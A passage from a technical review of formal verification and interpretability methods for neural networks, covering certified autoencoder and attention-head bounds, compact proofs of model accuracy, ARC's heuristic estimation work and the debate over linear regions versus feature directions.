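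A bound of 50 is still large. The boxes at this layer had a median radius of 0.69, so the certified error was roughly 70 times the largest change that rewording made to any coordinate of a typical sentence. For a quarter of the sentences, the bound was above 870. A further experiment gave every coordinate the same radius and compared set-based training with adversarial training, which adds the worst inputs found by a search to the training data. The median certified bounds were:

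| Radius of the box | Original | Adversarial training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.05 | 68 | 41 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 174 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 25,600 | 18,102 |

Retraining nearly tripled the bound for the smallest boxes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to the trade-off between accuracy and robustness, in which a network becomes less accurate near the original input but makes smaller errors further away. Set-based training is clearly better than adversarial training only in the last two rows.

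The retrained autoencoder also became sparser, although the new loss did not reward sparsity. It had about 14 active features on an original sentence, down from 74. However, 5,569 features could still become active somewhere in a typical box, compared with 8,433 before retraining.

The method uses the exact range of each feature's input to find which features are certain to stay in the top 20. A feature passes this test if fewer than 20 others have a maximum input at or above its minimum. Only two or three of the original top 20 passed. The retrained autoencoder had about 14 active features, so some of its top 20 were inactive even for the original sentence.

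Ladner and Althoff think the underlying model's fragility is a reasonable explanation. It is probably part of the answer, but the test is also pessimistic. It counts every feature that could overtake, even if no single input lets all of them do so at once, and it includes points in the box that don't correspond to any sentence. Two or three features are guaranteed to survive, and more may survive in practice, but an auditor who wants a guarantee has none for the other 17 or 18.

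### Connecting the layers

Each of these proofs starts from a box built from activations sampled at the relevant layer. Ladner and Althoff didn't propagate a set of input sentences through the earlier layers, because the enclosures become too loose and the whole model may be too large for one query. The main limitation of their results is that a rewording outside the sample could produce activations outside the box at some layer, and the bound on δ doesn't apply to those activations.

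They propose to fix it by verifying the model one block at a time, where a block is an attention layer and the MLP after it. Let X be the set of reworded inputs, and let B₁, B₂ and so on be boxes, one for the input of each block. Suppose that B₁ contains X and that a verifier proves, for every k, that block k maps every point of B_k into B_{k+1}. Then every input in X stays inside the boxes throughout the model, so each δ proved on a box holds for all of X.

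The scheme doesn't work yet because the boxes are too small to contain the output sets of the blocks before them. At layer 6 of GPT-2, they are about five times too small. Ladner and Althoff suggest running the verifier for longer, enlarging the boxes, or retraining parts of the language model so that its outputs vary less. If one block's output set shrinks, the next box can shrink too.

Closing a fivefold gap may be hard. In the table above, increasing the radius fivefold from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the best autoencoder's certified bound from 95 to 18,102. The comparison is rough because those boxes have a different shape from the sampled ones, but it suggests that simply enlarging the boxes would make δ useless. The current boxes also describe only the position of the chosen word. Attention uses other positions too, so a complete chain would need boxes for those.

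Even a complete chain would show only that each replacement network is close to its own part of the model, given the model's real activations. If someone replaced every layer at once, each layer would receive slightly wrong inputs from the one before. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, gives a bound for this case and proves it in Lean. If replacement block i differs from the original by at most ε_i on any input, and block j and its replacement can each magnify a difference by at most a factor L_j, the final outputs differ by at most

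$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j>i} L_j.$$

Multiplying these factors together can make the bound very large. Zhang and colleagues calculated upper limits of about 20, 9, 12 and 26 for the factors in a four-layer toy transformer. With those values, the bound multiplies an error in the first layer's output by about 2,800. Andric also has no proved values of ε_i for real models, only the largest errors on a set of recorded prompts. In the experiments, each replacement block is a copy of the original with the same weights, so it explains nothing new.

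### Certifying attention heads

Attention layers consist of several heads. For each position in the text, a head computes a score for every word it can read from there, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. Researchers often describe a head by where its weight goes, for example to an earlier occurrence of the same name. They usually base such descriptions on individual inputs, but Zhang and colleagues try to prove them for every input whose word vectors, as they enter the model, differ from those of a given input by at most ε in each coordinate.

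They define three certificates:

- *Top-k stability* means that the same k words receive the largest weights throughout the set.
- *Evidence mass* means that the total weight on a chosen group of words never falls below a threshold.
- *Entropy bounds* limit how concentrated the weights are. The entropy, −Σ s log s over the weights s, is low when a few words receive most of the weight.

All three use the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose a verifier has shown that the weights on three words lie in [0.45, 0.7], [0.2, 0.5] and [0.15, 0.3]. The first and third weights add up to at least 0.6, so the second can't exceed 0.4, and the first word always has the largest weight. The separate ranges alone would allow the second weight to be 0.5 while the first is 0.45. Similarly, the third weight is at most 0.3, so the first two add up to at least 0.7, whereas adding their lower limits would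 give only 0.65.

To certify the top word alone, there is no need to bound the weights. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so it is enough to show that no other word's score can catch up with the leader's. A score is the product of two vectors, and both depend on the input. Ordinary zonotopes contain only linear terms, so Zhang and colleagues use a version that also keeps products. The challenger's score minus the leader's then has the form c + a·α + αᵀHα, where the entries of α run from −1 to 1 and describe the change to the input. Here H is a symmetric matrix of coefficients. The difference is at most

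$$c + \sum_k |a_k| + \sum_k \max(0, H_{kk}) + \sum_{k<l} 2\,|H_{kl}|.$$

The third term omits negative values of H_kk because they multiply squares and so can't raise the total. If the bound is below zero for every challenger, the leader is certified. GPT-2 normalises its vectors before computing scores, which adds another error term with its own bound.

### Two heads with the same label

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) described a circuit in GPT-2 for completing sentences such as "After Ann and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to", where the right answer is Ann. The circuit includes duplicate-token heads, which attend from the second "Tom" to the first and signal that the name has occurred before. Two of them, heads 0.1 and 0.10, are in the model's first layer, layer 0.

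Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences of this type. At ε = 0.0005, they could certify the top word for head 0.10 on all 60 sentences, but for head 0.1 on only one. At ε = 0.001, they could certify it for head 0.10 on 57 sentences and for head 0.1 on none. At ε = 0.002, they could not certify it for either head on any sentence.

They overstate their case by describing this difference as invisible when one inspects single inputs. On the unchanged sentences, head 0.10 behaved as its label predicts in all 60 cases and head 0.1 in only 36, so ordinary testing would already have suggested that the label fits head 0.10 better. The certificates also show that head 0.10's behaviour holds throughout a small neighbourhood. Failure to certify doesn't prove that head 0.1 is unstable, but across this layer the method certified nearly as many cases as there were cases where searches found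 no counterexample, so most failures to certify probably reflect real instability.

The neighbourhoods are very small. Zhang and colleagues measured the distances between word vectors in BERT-tiny, a much smaller language model, and found that the closest pair differed by 0.030 in some coordinate. An ε of 0.001 is about 3% of that difference. If GPT-2's distances are similar, none of these neighbourhoods contains a sentence with one different word. Ladner and Althoff's boxes include real rewordings, but only at the layer where each proof begins. In a separate test on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues used sets spanned by five paraphrases and certified the top word in 43–57% of cases for one head and 0–57% for the other.

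Stability also has no fixed relation to importance. Heads 0.3 and 0.4 jointly kept their top words on all 60 sentences at ε = 0.001, but they aren't the heads that carry the duplicate-token label. A toy model with 1,218 parameters needed the less stable of two heads and could do without the other. The needed head's attention had to move with the input because the task was to find a marked word. A certificate that a head's attention stays put is good evidence of where the head attends, but not that the model depends on the head.

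### Estimated errors beyond the first layer

To certify a head in a later layer, Zhang and colleagues replace all the earlier layers with a linear approximation at the original input. The approximation needs an error bound, which depends on how much the model's gradient can change anywhere in the set. They estimate this by computing the gradient at 30 sampled points and taking the largest change, then enlarge the estimate by a safety factor. The results for GPT-2 models at ε = 0.001 were:

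| Model and layer | Top word certified | No counterexample found | Error from earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 70.2% | 72.7% | none |
| GPT-2, layer 1 | 47.9% | 78.1% | estimated |
| GPT-2, layer 2 | 27.1% | 62.5% | estimated |
| GPT-2 medium, layer 1 | 13.5% | 83.1% | estimated |

The layer-2 figures come from a single sentence.

The results with estimated errors are not proofs. The largest change among 30 sampled points may be smaller than the largest change in the whole set, and multiplying it by 1.5 or 2 doesn't guarantee an upper bound. When Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2's next-word predictions using a similar estimate multiplied by 1.5, a search found counterexamples to two of the certified results. They raised the factor to 2 and found no more counterexamples. At ε = 0.002, this change lowered the share of certified predictions from 54% to 40%, so the headline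 result depends on a factor chosen by testing.

They argue that the method remains sound because a proved error bound is always available as a fallback. In their four-layer toy model, the sampled estimate was at most 1.33% of that bound. This shows that the estimate is small, but not that it is accurate, since an estimate of zero would pass the same test. The reported certificates don't use the proved bound, so these results are better described as careful testing guided by an approximate model of the error.

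Head 0.10's certificates don't depend on this estimate, because the head is in the first layer and no layers precede it. Elsewhere in the first layer, Zhang and colleagues report certifying evidence mass in 95.4% of cases at ε = 0.001, but their search left only 89.0% without a counterexample. At ε = 0.005, the figures are 85.4% and 44.8%. If both figures in each pair describe the same cases and threshold, some of the certificates must be false. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the search finding changes that random sampling misses, but a counterexample refutes a certificate however it was found. The top-word figures for this layer don't conflict in this way.

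A proved bound on how much the gradient changes would make the later results genuine certificates. Zhang and colleagues suggest using intervals to bound the second derivatives to get this bound, but they haven't yet shown how many heads would still pass.

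## The view that understanding a network shortens proofs about it

In the last two sections, researchers started with an explanation and used a verifier to certify it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use an explanation to write a proof about the network. They judge the explanation by how short the proof is and how much it proves.

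If a network has finitely many possible inputs, one can always prove its exact accuracy by running it on all of them. This brute-force proof is very long and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. A good explanation of the network should make it possible to prove most of the true accuracy with a small fraction of the computation that brute force requires.

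Each of these proofs combines a general argument that a certain program never overestimates any network's accuracy with a record of running that program on the network in question. The record is much longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The program gives a valid lower bound on accuracy even if the explanation of the network is wrong, but a wrong explanation makes the bound weak.

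The specification also differs from local robustness because it concerns average accuracy over all possible inputs. A proof that accuracy is at least 95% does not establish whether the network is correct on the other 5%.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each network has one attention head and no MLP, so it has no ReLUs or linear regions. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

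The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Increasing a number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.24, which softmax turns into 3.4 times as much weight. If the inputs are 12, 50, 3 and 47, then 50 gets about 41 times the weight of 47 and almost 98% of the total.

The first proof shorter than brute force relies on the head's output being a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. A simplified version of an input keeps the largest and last numbers and replaces all the others with a single value from the original. Gross and colleagues show that if the network is right on every simplified version of an input, it must be right on the input itself. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three values, however long the input is.

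Shorter proofs check only pairs of values. They rely on the head giving more weight to larger numbers. If all the smaller numbers are far enough below the largest, they get so little weight that the proof can use a worst-case bound on what they contribute. The required gap is usually between 1 and 5. In one network, about 7% of inputs have numbers too close together for this argument, so they count as failures in the proof.

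The last step is to simplify the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head might attend to. Nearly all the variation in the table follows one pattern, in which the score rises with the attended number and hardly depends on the last number. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof can use it in place of the table and bound the remainder.

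The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with operations rounded to the nearest power of two. The last column shows how many numbers are needed to describe the network's behaviour, given the explanation.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
| Combinations of three values | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
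| Pairs of values | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Pairs, with simplified attention | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |
| The same, with a cheaper bound on the remainder | 2 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

The second row is the best evidence for this view. A modest amount of understanding makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the proven accuracy by less than five percentage points. The advantage grows with longer inputs. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, while the three-value proof takes under two minutes and proves 88.4% accuracy on average.

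The lower rows are less convincing. Simplifying the attention scores lowers the proved accuracy without saving any operations for a network of this size. Gross and colleagues had no comparable shortcut for the part of the head that copies numbers, which still accounts for most of the computation. They also acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

The results show that faithful explanations give better bounds. For a fixed proof method, networks whose attention scores came closer to a single pattern tended to have higher proved accuracy. In the clearest case, this closeness accounted for 41% of the variation between networks.

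However, the bound also depends on the proof writer's skill. Bounding the parts of a sum separately can give a weak result, as interval bounds did for the two-unit network. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss by moving the average of one part into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the bound from the pairs proof falls from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the explanation is the same.

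### Structureless error

Every explanation leaves something out. A proof must assume that the omitted parts take the most harmful values possible, rather than replace them with constants. Gross and colleagues found that even small omissions can make the bound useless, because the worst-case errors multiply as they pass through the network. They call this compounding structureless error and consider it a key obstacle to compact proofs.

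The attention scores provide an example. The table of scores is the product of four matrices. Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each matrix, which left four remainders that look like noise. The product of these remainders is the error that the proof must bound. What matters is how much it can change the difference between two scores in the same row. In one network, they obtained these bounds:

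| Method | Bound |
|---|---|
| Multiply all four remainders (exact) | 1.85 |
| Multiply some of them and bound the rest | 5.67 |
| Multiply the largest singular values of the four | 43 |
| Bound row differences one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes of the four | 2,732 |

On this scale, increasing a number by 1 raises its score by about 7, so the true error is harmless. With a bound of 97, the proof must allow for the possibility that a number 13 below the largest gets more attention than the largest. This bound causes the drop to 31.6% in the last row of the earlier table.

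The true error is small because most of the contributions cancel. If 1,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically around 0.3, but their sizes alone don't rule out a sum of 10. Adding them up would prove that they cancel, but the proof was supposed to avoid that long calculation.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors don't compound. If so, someone could understand everything meaningful about a network and still have no short proof of its accuracy. This would weaken the link between understanding and proof length, especially in deep networks, where errors can compound across more layers.

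### Adding with 512 ReLUs

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to a transformer with an MLP of 512 ReLUs. The network adds two numbers a and b modulo 59, returning the remainder when a + b is divided by 59. Earlier researchers had found that it represents numbers as angles, and that the MLP turns an angle of k(a + b)/2 into k(a + b), for a few frequencies k. The network then scores each possible answer c by how closely its angle matches k(a + b). The earlier researchers had established what the MLP does only by running it on every input.

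Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Each ReLU responds mainly to one frequency and has its own angle φ, while its output weights correspond to an angle of almost exactly 2φ. The values of φ are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding the outputs of these ReLUs is therefore like adding the areas of thin rectangles under a curve, and the total approximates

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

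The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

The error bound uses the identity ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first term is linear, so it can be summarised exactly. The second is half the absolute value that our two-unit network computes. The corresponding curve has a slope of at most 2, which limits how far each rectangle can be from the true area. One pass over the neurons then gives a bound that holds for every a, b and c.

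For the four main frequencies, this bound was between 48% and 70% of the average size of the integral, while the true error was 3–5%. An MLP that always output zero would have an average error of 100%, so a bound below 100% is informative, but these bounds are still far too loose to prove that the network adds correctly. Much of the looseness comes from gaps and overlaps between rectangles, which partly cancel in ways that Yip and colleagues couldn't calculate efficiently.

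The analysis also showed, as earlier explanations had not, that the main frequencies give a weak signal for some pairs of inputs and that the network compensates with a second set at twice those frequencies.

Piecewise linearity helps here because multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. This lets Yip and colleagues separate the strength of the signal from its angle. The proof doesn't use the linear regions. Its limit on the slope applies to the whole curve, so it doesn't need to track which units turn on or off as a or b changes.

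### Using symmetry instead of regions

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024; not the *VeriX* team) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Their main networks have one hidden layer of ReLUs and take two permutations of five objects, x and y, and return the permutation that results from combining them. There are 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 input pairs.

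Two earlier papers had given different explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found a more complete one, in which the neurons form groups and changing x or y only rearranges the roles of the neurons within each group. The score for a possible answer z then depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when z is correct. A network that matched this explanation exactly would answer every pair correctly by the same margin, so running it on one pair would be enough to check them all.

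Their program uses the explanation to build this idealised network and calculates its margin. For each pair, it then bounds how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones, and counts the pair as proved if the margin is larger than that bound. This applies the transfer rule from the first section to one pair at a time.

On 100 networks, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and its speed advantage should grow with larger groups. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks but proved nothing for about half. A similar program based on one of the earlier explanations, which sorts permutations into sets called cosets, proved nothing for any network.

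When Wu and colleagues examined the networks with poor bounds, they found that many didn't fit their explanation. In some, for example, the groups of neurons were incomplete. Ordinary experiments would have been less revealing than the poor bounds, because interventions designed to test the coset explanation supported it even on a network where it couldn't be right.

However, a poor bound is weaker evidence about an explanation than a good bound is. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their program for the coset explanation may have computed a more pessimistic bound than necessary, so the score of 0% doesn't show that the explanation is worthless.

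Symmetry does most of the work in these proofs, but the networks also contain one small circuit in which the linear regions explain everything. Let ρ be 1 for an even permutation and −1 for an odd one. Up to scale, the circuit computes

$$\rho(z)\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}[\rho(x)-\rho(y)]-\mathrm{ReLU}[\rho(y)-\rho(x)]\big).$$

These are the two units of our running example, with ρ(x) and ρ(y) as inputs. If x and y are both even or both odd, neither unit is on and the circuit favours even answers. Otherwise one unit outputs 2, the bracket becomes −1, and the circuit favours odd answers. In the running example, both units are off only on a line, but here they are off for half of all input pairs.

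### From hand-written proofs to language models

Each of these proofs required people to study one kind of network closely. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate this work using a crosscoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs several layers from a single list of features. The proof carries the error from layer to layer, as Andric's bound for replacement blocks does.

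Some of the error each layer adds arises because several features can affect the same neuron. The proof treats the strongest feature at each neuron as the explanation and assumes the worst case for the rest. This replaces ReLU(z) with the cruder bound |z|, which discards information about whether the neuron is on.

The resulting bounds give useful information about a single MLP layer but none about a whole model. In ordinary crosscoders for a small story-writing model, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature contribution at a typical neuron. Penalising the other contributions during training raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full reconstruction's performance in the model's middle layer, compared with 10% without the penalty. The penalty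 makes the explanation simpler, but the error still compounds from layer to layer.

Researchers could also change the network itself. The conference slides for *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) suggest fine-tuning, heuristic arguments or sampling as remedies for compounding errors. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta and colleagues on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretations. If fine-tuning could remove the unexplained remainders, a proof would no longer have to assume the worst about them, but it would apply only to the fine-tuned network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly as a test of explanations because the proofs reward both accuracy and simplicity. They regard scaling to much larger models as an open problem.

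### Replacing proofs with estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, is looking for formal explanations that don't have to be proofs. Its approach builds on a 2022 proposal by Christiano, Neyman and Xu to treat quantities as independent until someone finds a reason to think they are related. The result is a heuristic estimate, which new arguments can raise or lower.

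A rough calculation with the four noisy matrices shows the appeal. Define a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The product of the four remainders can have a size of at most 1,932, which is the product of their sizes. If their entries were independent with random signs, each of the three multiplications would typically reduce this maximum by a factor of √32, because each entry of a product is a sum of 32 terms. This gives an estimate of 1,932/32^1.5, or about 10.7, close to the true size of about 12.

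The same calculation shows the risk. If the entries of the product also followed a bell curve, the largest difference within a row would be around 1, but the true value is 1.85. The proved bounds were much looser, but all were at least as large as the true value.

ARC's researchers have also proposed a way to score explanations without proofs, called surprise accounting. The score is the sum of how surprising the explanation is and how surprising the network's behaviour remains once one accepts it. Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes/no questions correctly. With no explanation, the total is 1,000 bits of surprise, one for each answer, because a random guess would be right half the time. An explanation that lists all the answers doesn't lower the total, because the list itself contains 1,000 bits. An explanation that contains only 50 bits of surprise and makes every answer expected lowers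 the total to 50. Like proof length, surprise accounting penalises explanations that merely restate what the network does.

ARC's current work focuses on estimating quantities such as the probability of a catastrophic failure. 4o4-ai's *competing with sampling* gives an example from ARC in which a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials to observe such a failure. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability from about three million samples and multiply the results.

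The example illustrates ARC's matching sampling principle, the conjecture that, with enough advice about a model's structure, some estimation method that uses that structure can always do at least as well as random sampling. ARC reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on averages of random products, and has launched a public contest to improve its estimates for MLPs with random weights. Random networks are a natural place to start because they are entirely structureless noise, but trained networks also have structure that an estimator must account for.

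According to PulseAugur's *ARC details AI alignment research pipeline using mechanistic estimators*, ARC plans to find this structure by monitoring the network during training, then turn the structure into advice for the estimator. In *returning to arc*, ARC's executive director calls the wider agenda "an ambitious bet".

Giving up proof matters most when the independence assumption is wrong. In ARC's example, if all three conditions had the same hidden cause, the probability of failure could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A proof that used only the three separate probabilities could guarantee only that the probability is at most one in a million, but that bound would hold however the conditions were related. The heuristic estimate would be wrong until someone discovered the shared cause, which sampling each condition separately would not reveal.

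## The view that linear regions are the wrong unit of explanation

The proofs in the last section explained ReLU networks through angles and symmetries, mostly without using the linear regions. Sceptics about regions would expect this. They accept that the regions describe a ReLU network exactly, but doubt that the regions match anything the network has learned.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) makes the fullest case for regions. It calls the regions polytopes and proposes a group of neighbouring polytopes as the basic unit for describing a network. These polytopes usually divide the activations at a hidden layer, not the network's inputs. Two activation vectors belong to the same polytope if they switch on the same units from that layer onwards.

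### Why directions seemed insufficient

Most interpretability researchers look for features in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. The further an activation vector extends along a direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Single units are often a poor choice because they can respond to unrelated things. For example, one unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A well-chosen combination of units is more likely to have one meaning.

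Black and colleagues saw two problems with directions. The first is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units. The features' directions can't then all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. ReLUs help by staying off when the interference is small. Suppose one unit responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A later unit can detect cars by turning on only when both are active. Describing this requires knowing which units are on, and a list of directions doesn't include that.

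The second problem is that a direction keeps its meaning only over some range of activation sizes, and the directions view doesn't specify that range. In a purely linear network, doubling a layer's activations doubles every score and leaves the winning label unchanged. But when Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a picture of a cougar, the label changed to cheetah. They hoped that the boundaries between linear regions would specify the range.

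### What the experiments found

They first grouped activation vectors by distance, using a standard clustering algorithm. In InceptionV1 and GPT-2, most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or a particular emotional state. They then kept only the activation patterns and measured the distance between two patterns by how many units differed. The clusters still made sense. In GPT-2, one cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials.

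This is weaker evidence for regions than it may seem, because a small enough neighbourhood in any fairly smooth network should contain similar things. Black and colleagues point out that this is why nearest-neighbour search works. It would be more surprising if a direction with several meanings split into stretches with one meaning each. A commenter under the Alignment Forum version of the paper asked whether Black and colleagues had tested this. Sharkey had explained that for GPT-2 small they clustered the MLP's whole hidden layer, 3,072 numbers for each word piece, so the published clusters don't show whether individual directions split this way.

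In another test, Black and colleagues found evidence against the strong form of their own view. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 small with a method that approximates the activations as sums of non-negative parts. Most of the directions had a single meaning, whereas many should have changed meaning across region boundaries if meaning depended mainly on the region. They concluded that some directions stay coherent across all the regions of a layer.

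To test whether boundaries between regions follow boundaries between concepts, they measured boundary density between pairs of activation vectors a and b:

$$\text{density}(a,b)=\frac{\text{number of units that are on for one vector and off for the other}}{\text{distance between } a \text{ and } b}.$$

Dividing by distance matters because images of different classes also tend to be further apart. In the trained InceptionV1, density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but far too consistent to be chance. It grew in layers closer to the output and didn't appear in an untrained network.

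The scaling experiment only partly confirmed Black and colleagues' prediction that the label would change where an activation vector crossed many boundaries. As they shrank a vector towards zero, it crossed a dense shell of boundaries about halfway there, which was absent in untrained networks. But as they enlarged it, the label often changed where boundaries were sparse. They suggest that large vectors can move a long way even under small transformations, and conclude that the boundaries mark only the lower end of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

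### The case against regions

One sceptical commenter under the forum post was probably Neel Nanda, since the comment cites "my modular addition work" and Nanda says in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers* that he was the main person on such a project. The commenter pointed out that every ReLU network manipulates polytopes, even one with random weights, so the existence of regions gives no information about what a network has learned. Black and colleagues can partly answer this, because their density result concerns where training puts the boundaries, and the untrained network failed the density test.

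A more practical objection is that there are too many regions to name one by one. Black and colleagues drew a two-dimensional slice through the activations entering one late layer of InceptionV1, a space with 40,768 dimensions, and even that slice contained a great many regions. They therefore proposed naming groups of regions.

Grouping regions doesn't solve the harder problem, which is that features combine. Another commenter gave the example of a photo of a duck and a feature for "taken on a sunny day". If features are directions, one can add the sunny-day direction to the duck's activations and hope to get a duck on a sunny day. It isn't clear what one would add if the feature were a group of regions. Twenty features that can each be present or absent need 20 directions, but they have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and each could need its own group of regions.

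Black and colleagues recognised this. They describe clustering as a list of features of which only one can be active at a time, and say they aren't sure that the benefits of using regions outweigh the drawbacks. Sharkey suggested looking for directions among the activation patterns, so that a feature would be a set of units that tend to switch together. But Sharkey also expected these directions to interact, in which case adding them wouldn't always work.

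The best reply from defenders of linear regions is that directions face a similar difficulty. Even if we had a complete list of feature directions, each combination of features would produce its own interference and might turn on a different set of units. To predict what the next layer will do, we would often have to calculate which units are on, and a good explanation should make that unnecessary.

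The commenter who was probably Nanda thought this misunderstood the directions view, which doesn't require the whole network to be linear. The view is that directions have meaning at certain points, usually after a nonlinear step, and that the nonlinear steps turn one set of meaningful directions into another. A circuit is meant to explain how they do so. The modular addition network fits this description well, because Yip and colleagues explained the combined effect of its ReLUs without following any one activation pattern.

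### Two regions with one idea

The running example supports the sceptics' view that linear regions are the wrong unit of explanation. The network computes the distance between its two inputs, but the formula for each of its two regions gives that distance on only one side of the diagonal. Someone who saw only the region below the diagonal would reasonably conclude that the network subtracts its second input from its first, which is wrong for the other half of the square.

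After the ReLUs, however, the distance is a direction. Inputs below the diagonal produce hidden activations of the form (v₁, 0), and inputs above it produce (0, v₂). The output is

$$y = v_1 + v_2 = (1,1)\cdot(v_1,v_2),$$

so position along the direction (1, 1) gives the distance in both regions. The ReLUs are still essential, because no direction in the original inputs gives the distance everywhere. An adequate explanation needs the direction and also an account of how the two units fold the input space to produce it.

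Black and colleagues' idea of grouping neighbouring regions doesn't help here, because the two regions' activation patterns differ in both units and their formulas are exact opposites. Black and colleagues expect neighbouring regions to apply similar transformations, since their patterns usually differ in one unit. Sharkey accepted in the forum discussion that the difference across a boundary can be arbitrarily large if a unit's weights are large enough.

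Boundary density also gives the wrong answer here. In the three-label version of the network, where "close" always scores 1/2, the inputs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9) have opposite labels, while (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) are both labeled "close". Each pair differs in both units, but the first pair is 0.99 apart and the second only 0.14, so the density is about 2 between the inputs with opposite labels and about 14 between those with the same label. The network's only region boundary runs through the middle of the "close" label, not where the label changes. A hand-built network with two units can't refute a result averaged over many images, but it shows that region boundaries and label boundaries need not coincide.

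### When a direction determines the region

The scale problem disappears in the special case where every boundary passes through the origin. Sharkey noted in the discussion that all the regions then extend outwards forever and "polytopes will essentially be directions". The boundaries of a ReLU network without bias terms all pass through the origin, because multiplying its inputs by a positive number doesn't change which units are on.

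The running example has no biases, and its one boundary, the diagonal, passes through the origin, so scaling a vector up keeps it in the same region. Every direction on the same side of the diagonal leads into the same region, so a region doesn't have a direction of its own. Scaling can also change the label within a region. Doubling (0.4, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) changes the label from "close" to "first is much larger" because the score for "close" stays at 1/2. Scaling is thus another way to change a label far from any boundary, as Black and colleagues did when they enlarged activations.

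Transformers such as GPT-2 come close to the special case for a different reason. Before each MLP, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the average of a vector's coordinates from each coordinate, then divides by their standard deviation. Multiplying the vector by a positive number scales the differences and the standard deviation equally, so the result stays the same, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that LayerNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) both become about (−1.22, 0, 1.22).

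*Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, a follow-up post, uses this to argue that scaling a residual-stream vector can't move it into another region of the next MLP. The argument is correct, but "monosemantic" there means only that the MLP applies the same linear formula all along the direction. A direction that responded to both dog noses and metal poles would still count as monosemantic in this sense.

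The result also covers only one direction at a time. If a second feature adds (3, 0, 0) to the vector (1, 2, 3), LayerNorm turns the sum into about (1.22, −1.22, 0), and a unit that reads the first coordinate switches from off to on. A commenter raised this problem, and the post's author agreed that it remains open. The author proposed rotating a normalised vector gradually towards a feature's direction and measuring how smoothly the MLP's output changes. If it changes smoothly, researchers could probably ignore the regions in practice. Sharkey similarly held that LayerNorm may push networks towards meaningful directions, but that each layer is still nonlinear and some part of the explanation has to account for that.

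### Where boundaries move during training

Later work gives more support to the idea that training puts boundaries in meaningful places. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked the density of regions around data points during training. To measure this density around a point x, they chose several random directions at right angles to one another and took the points at distance r on either side of x along each one. They then ran the network on all these points and counted the units in each layer that were on for some points and off for others.

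In a verifier's terms, this count is a lower bound on the number of unstable units in a small neighbourhood of x. It can miss units that switch only somewhere between the sampled points, and it becomes less reliable in deep networks when r is large.

Humayun and colleagues found that the density of linear regions around the data usually falls early in training, then rises, then falls again. During the second fall, the boundaries between regions move away from the data and gather near the decision boundary, where the network's label changes. They call this region migration. In a network with four layers of 200 ReLUs, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, region migration began after about 10,000 training steps. Around the same time, the network started to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

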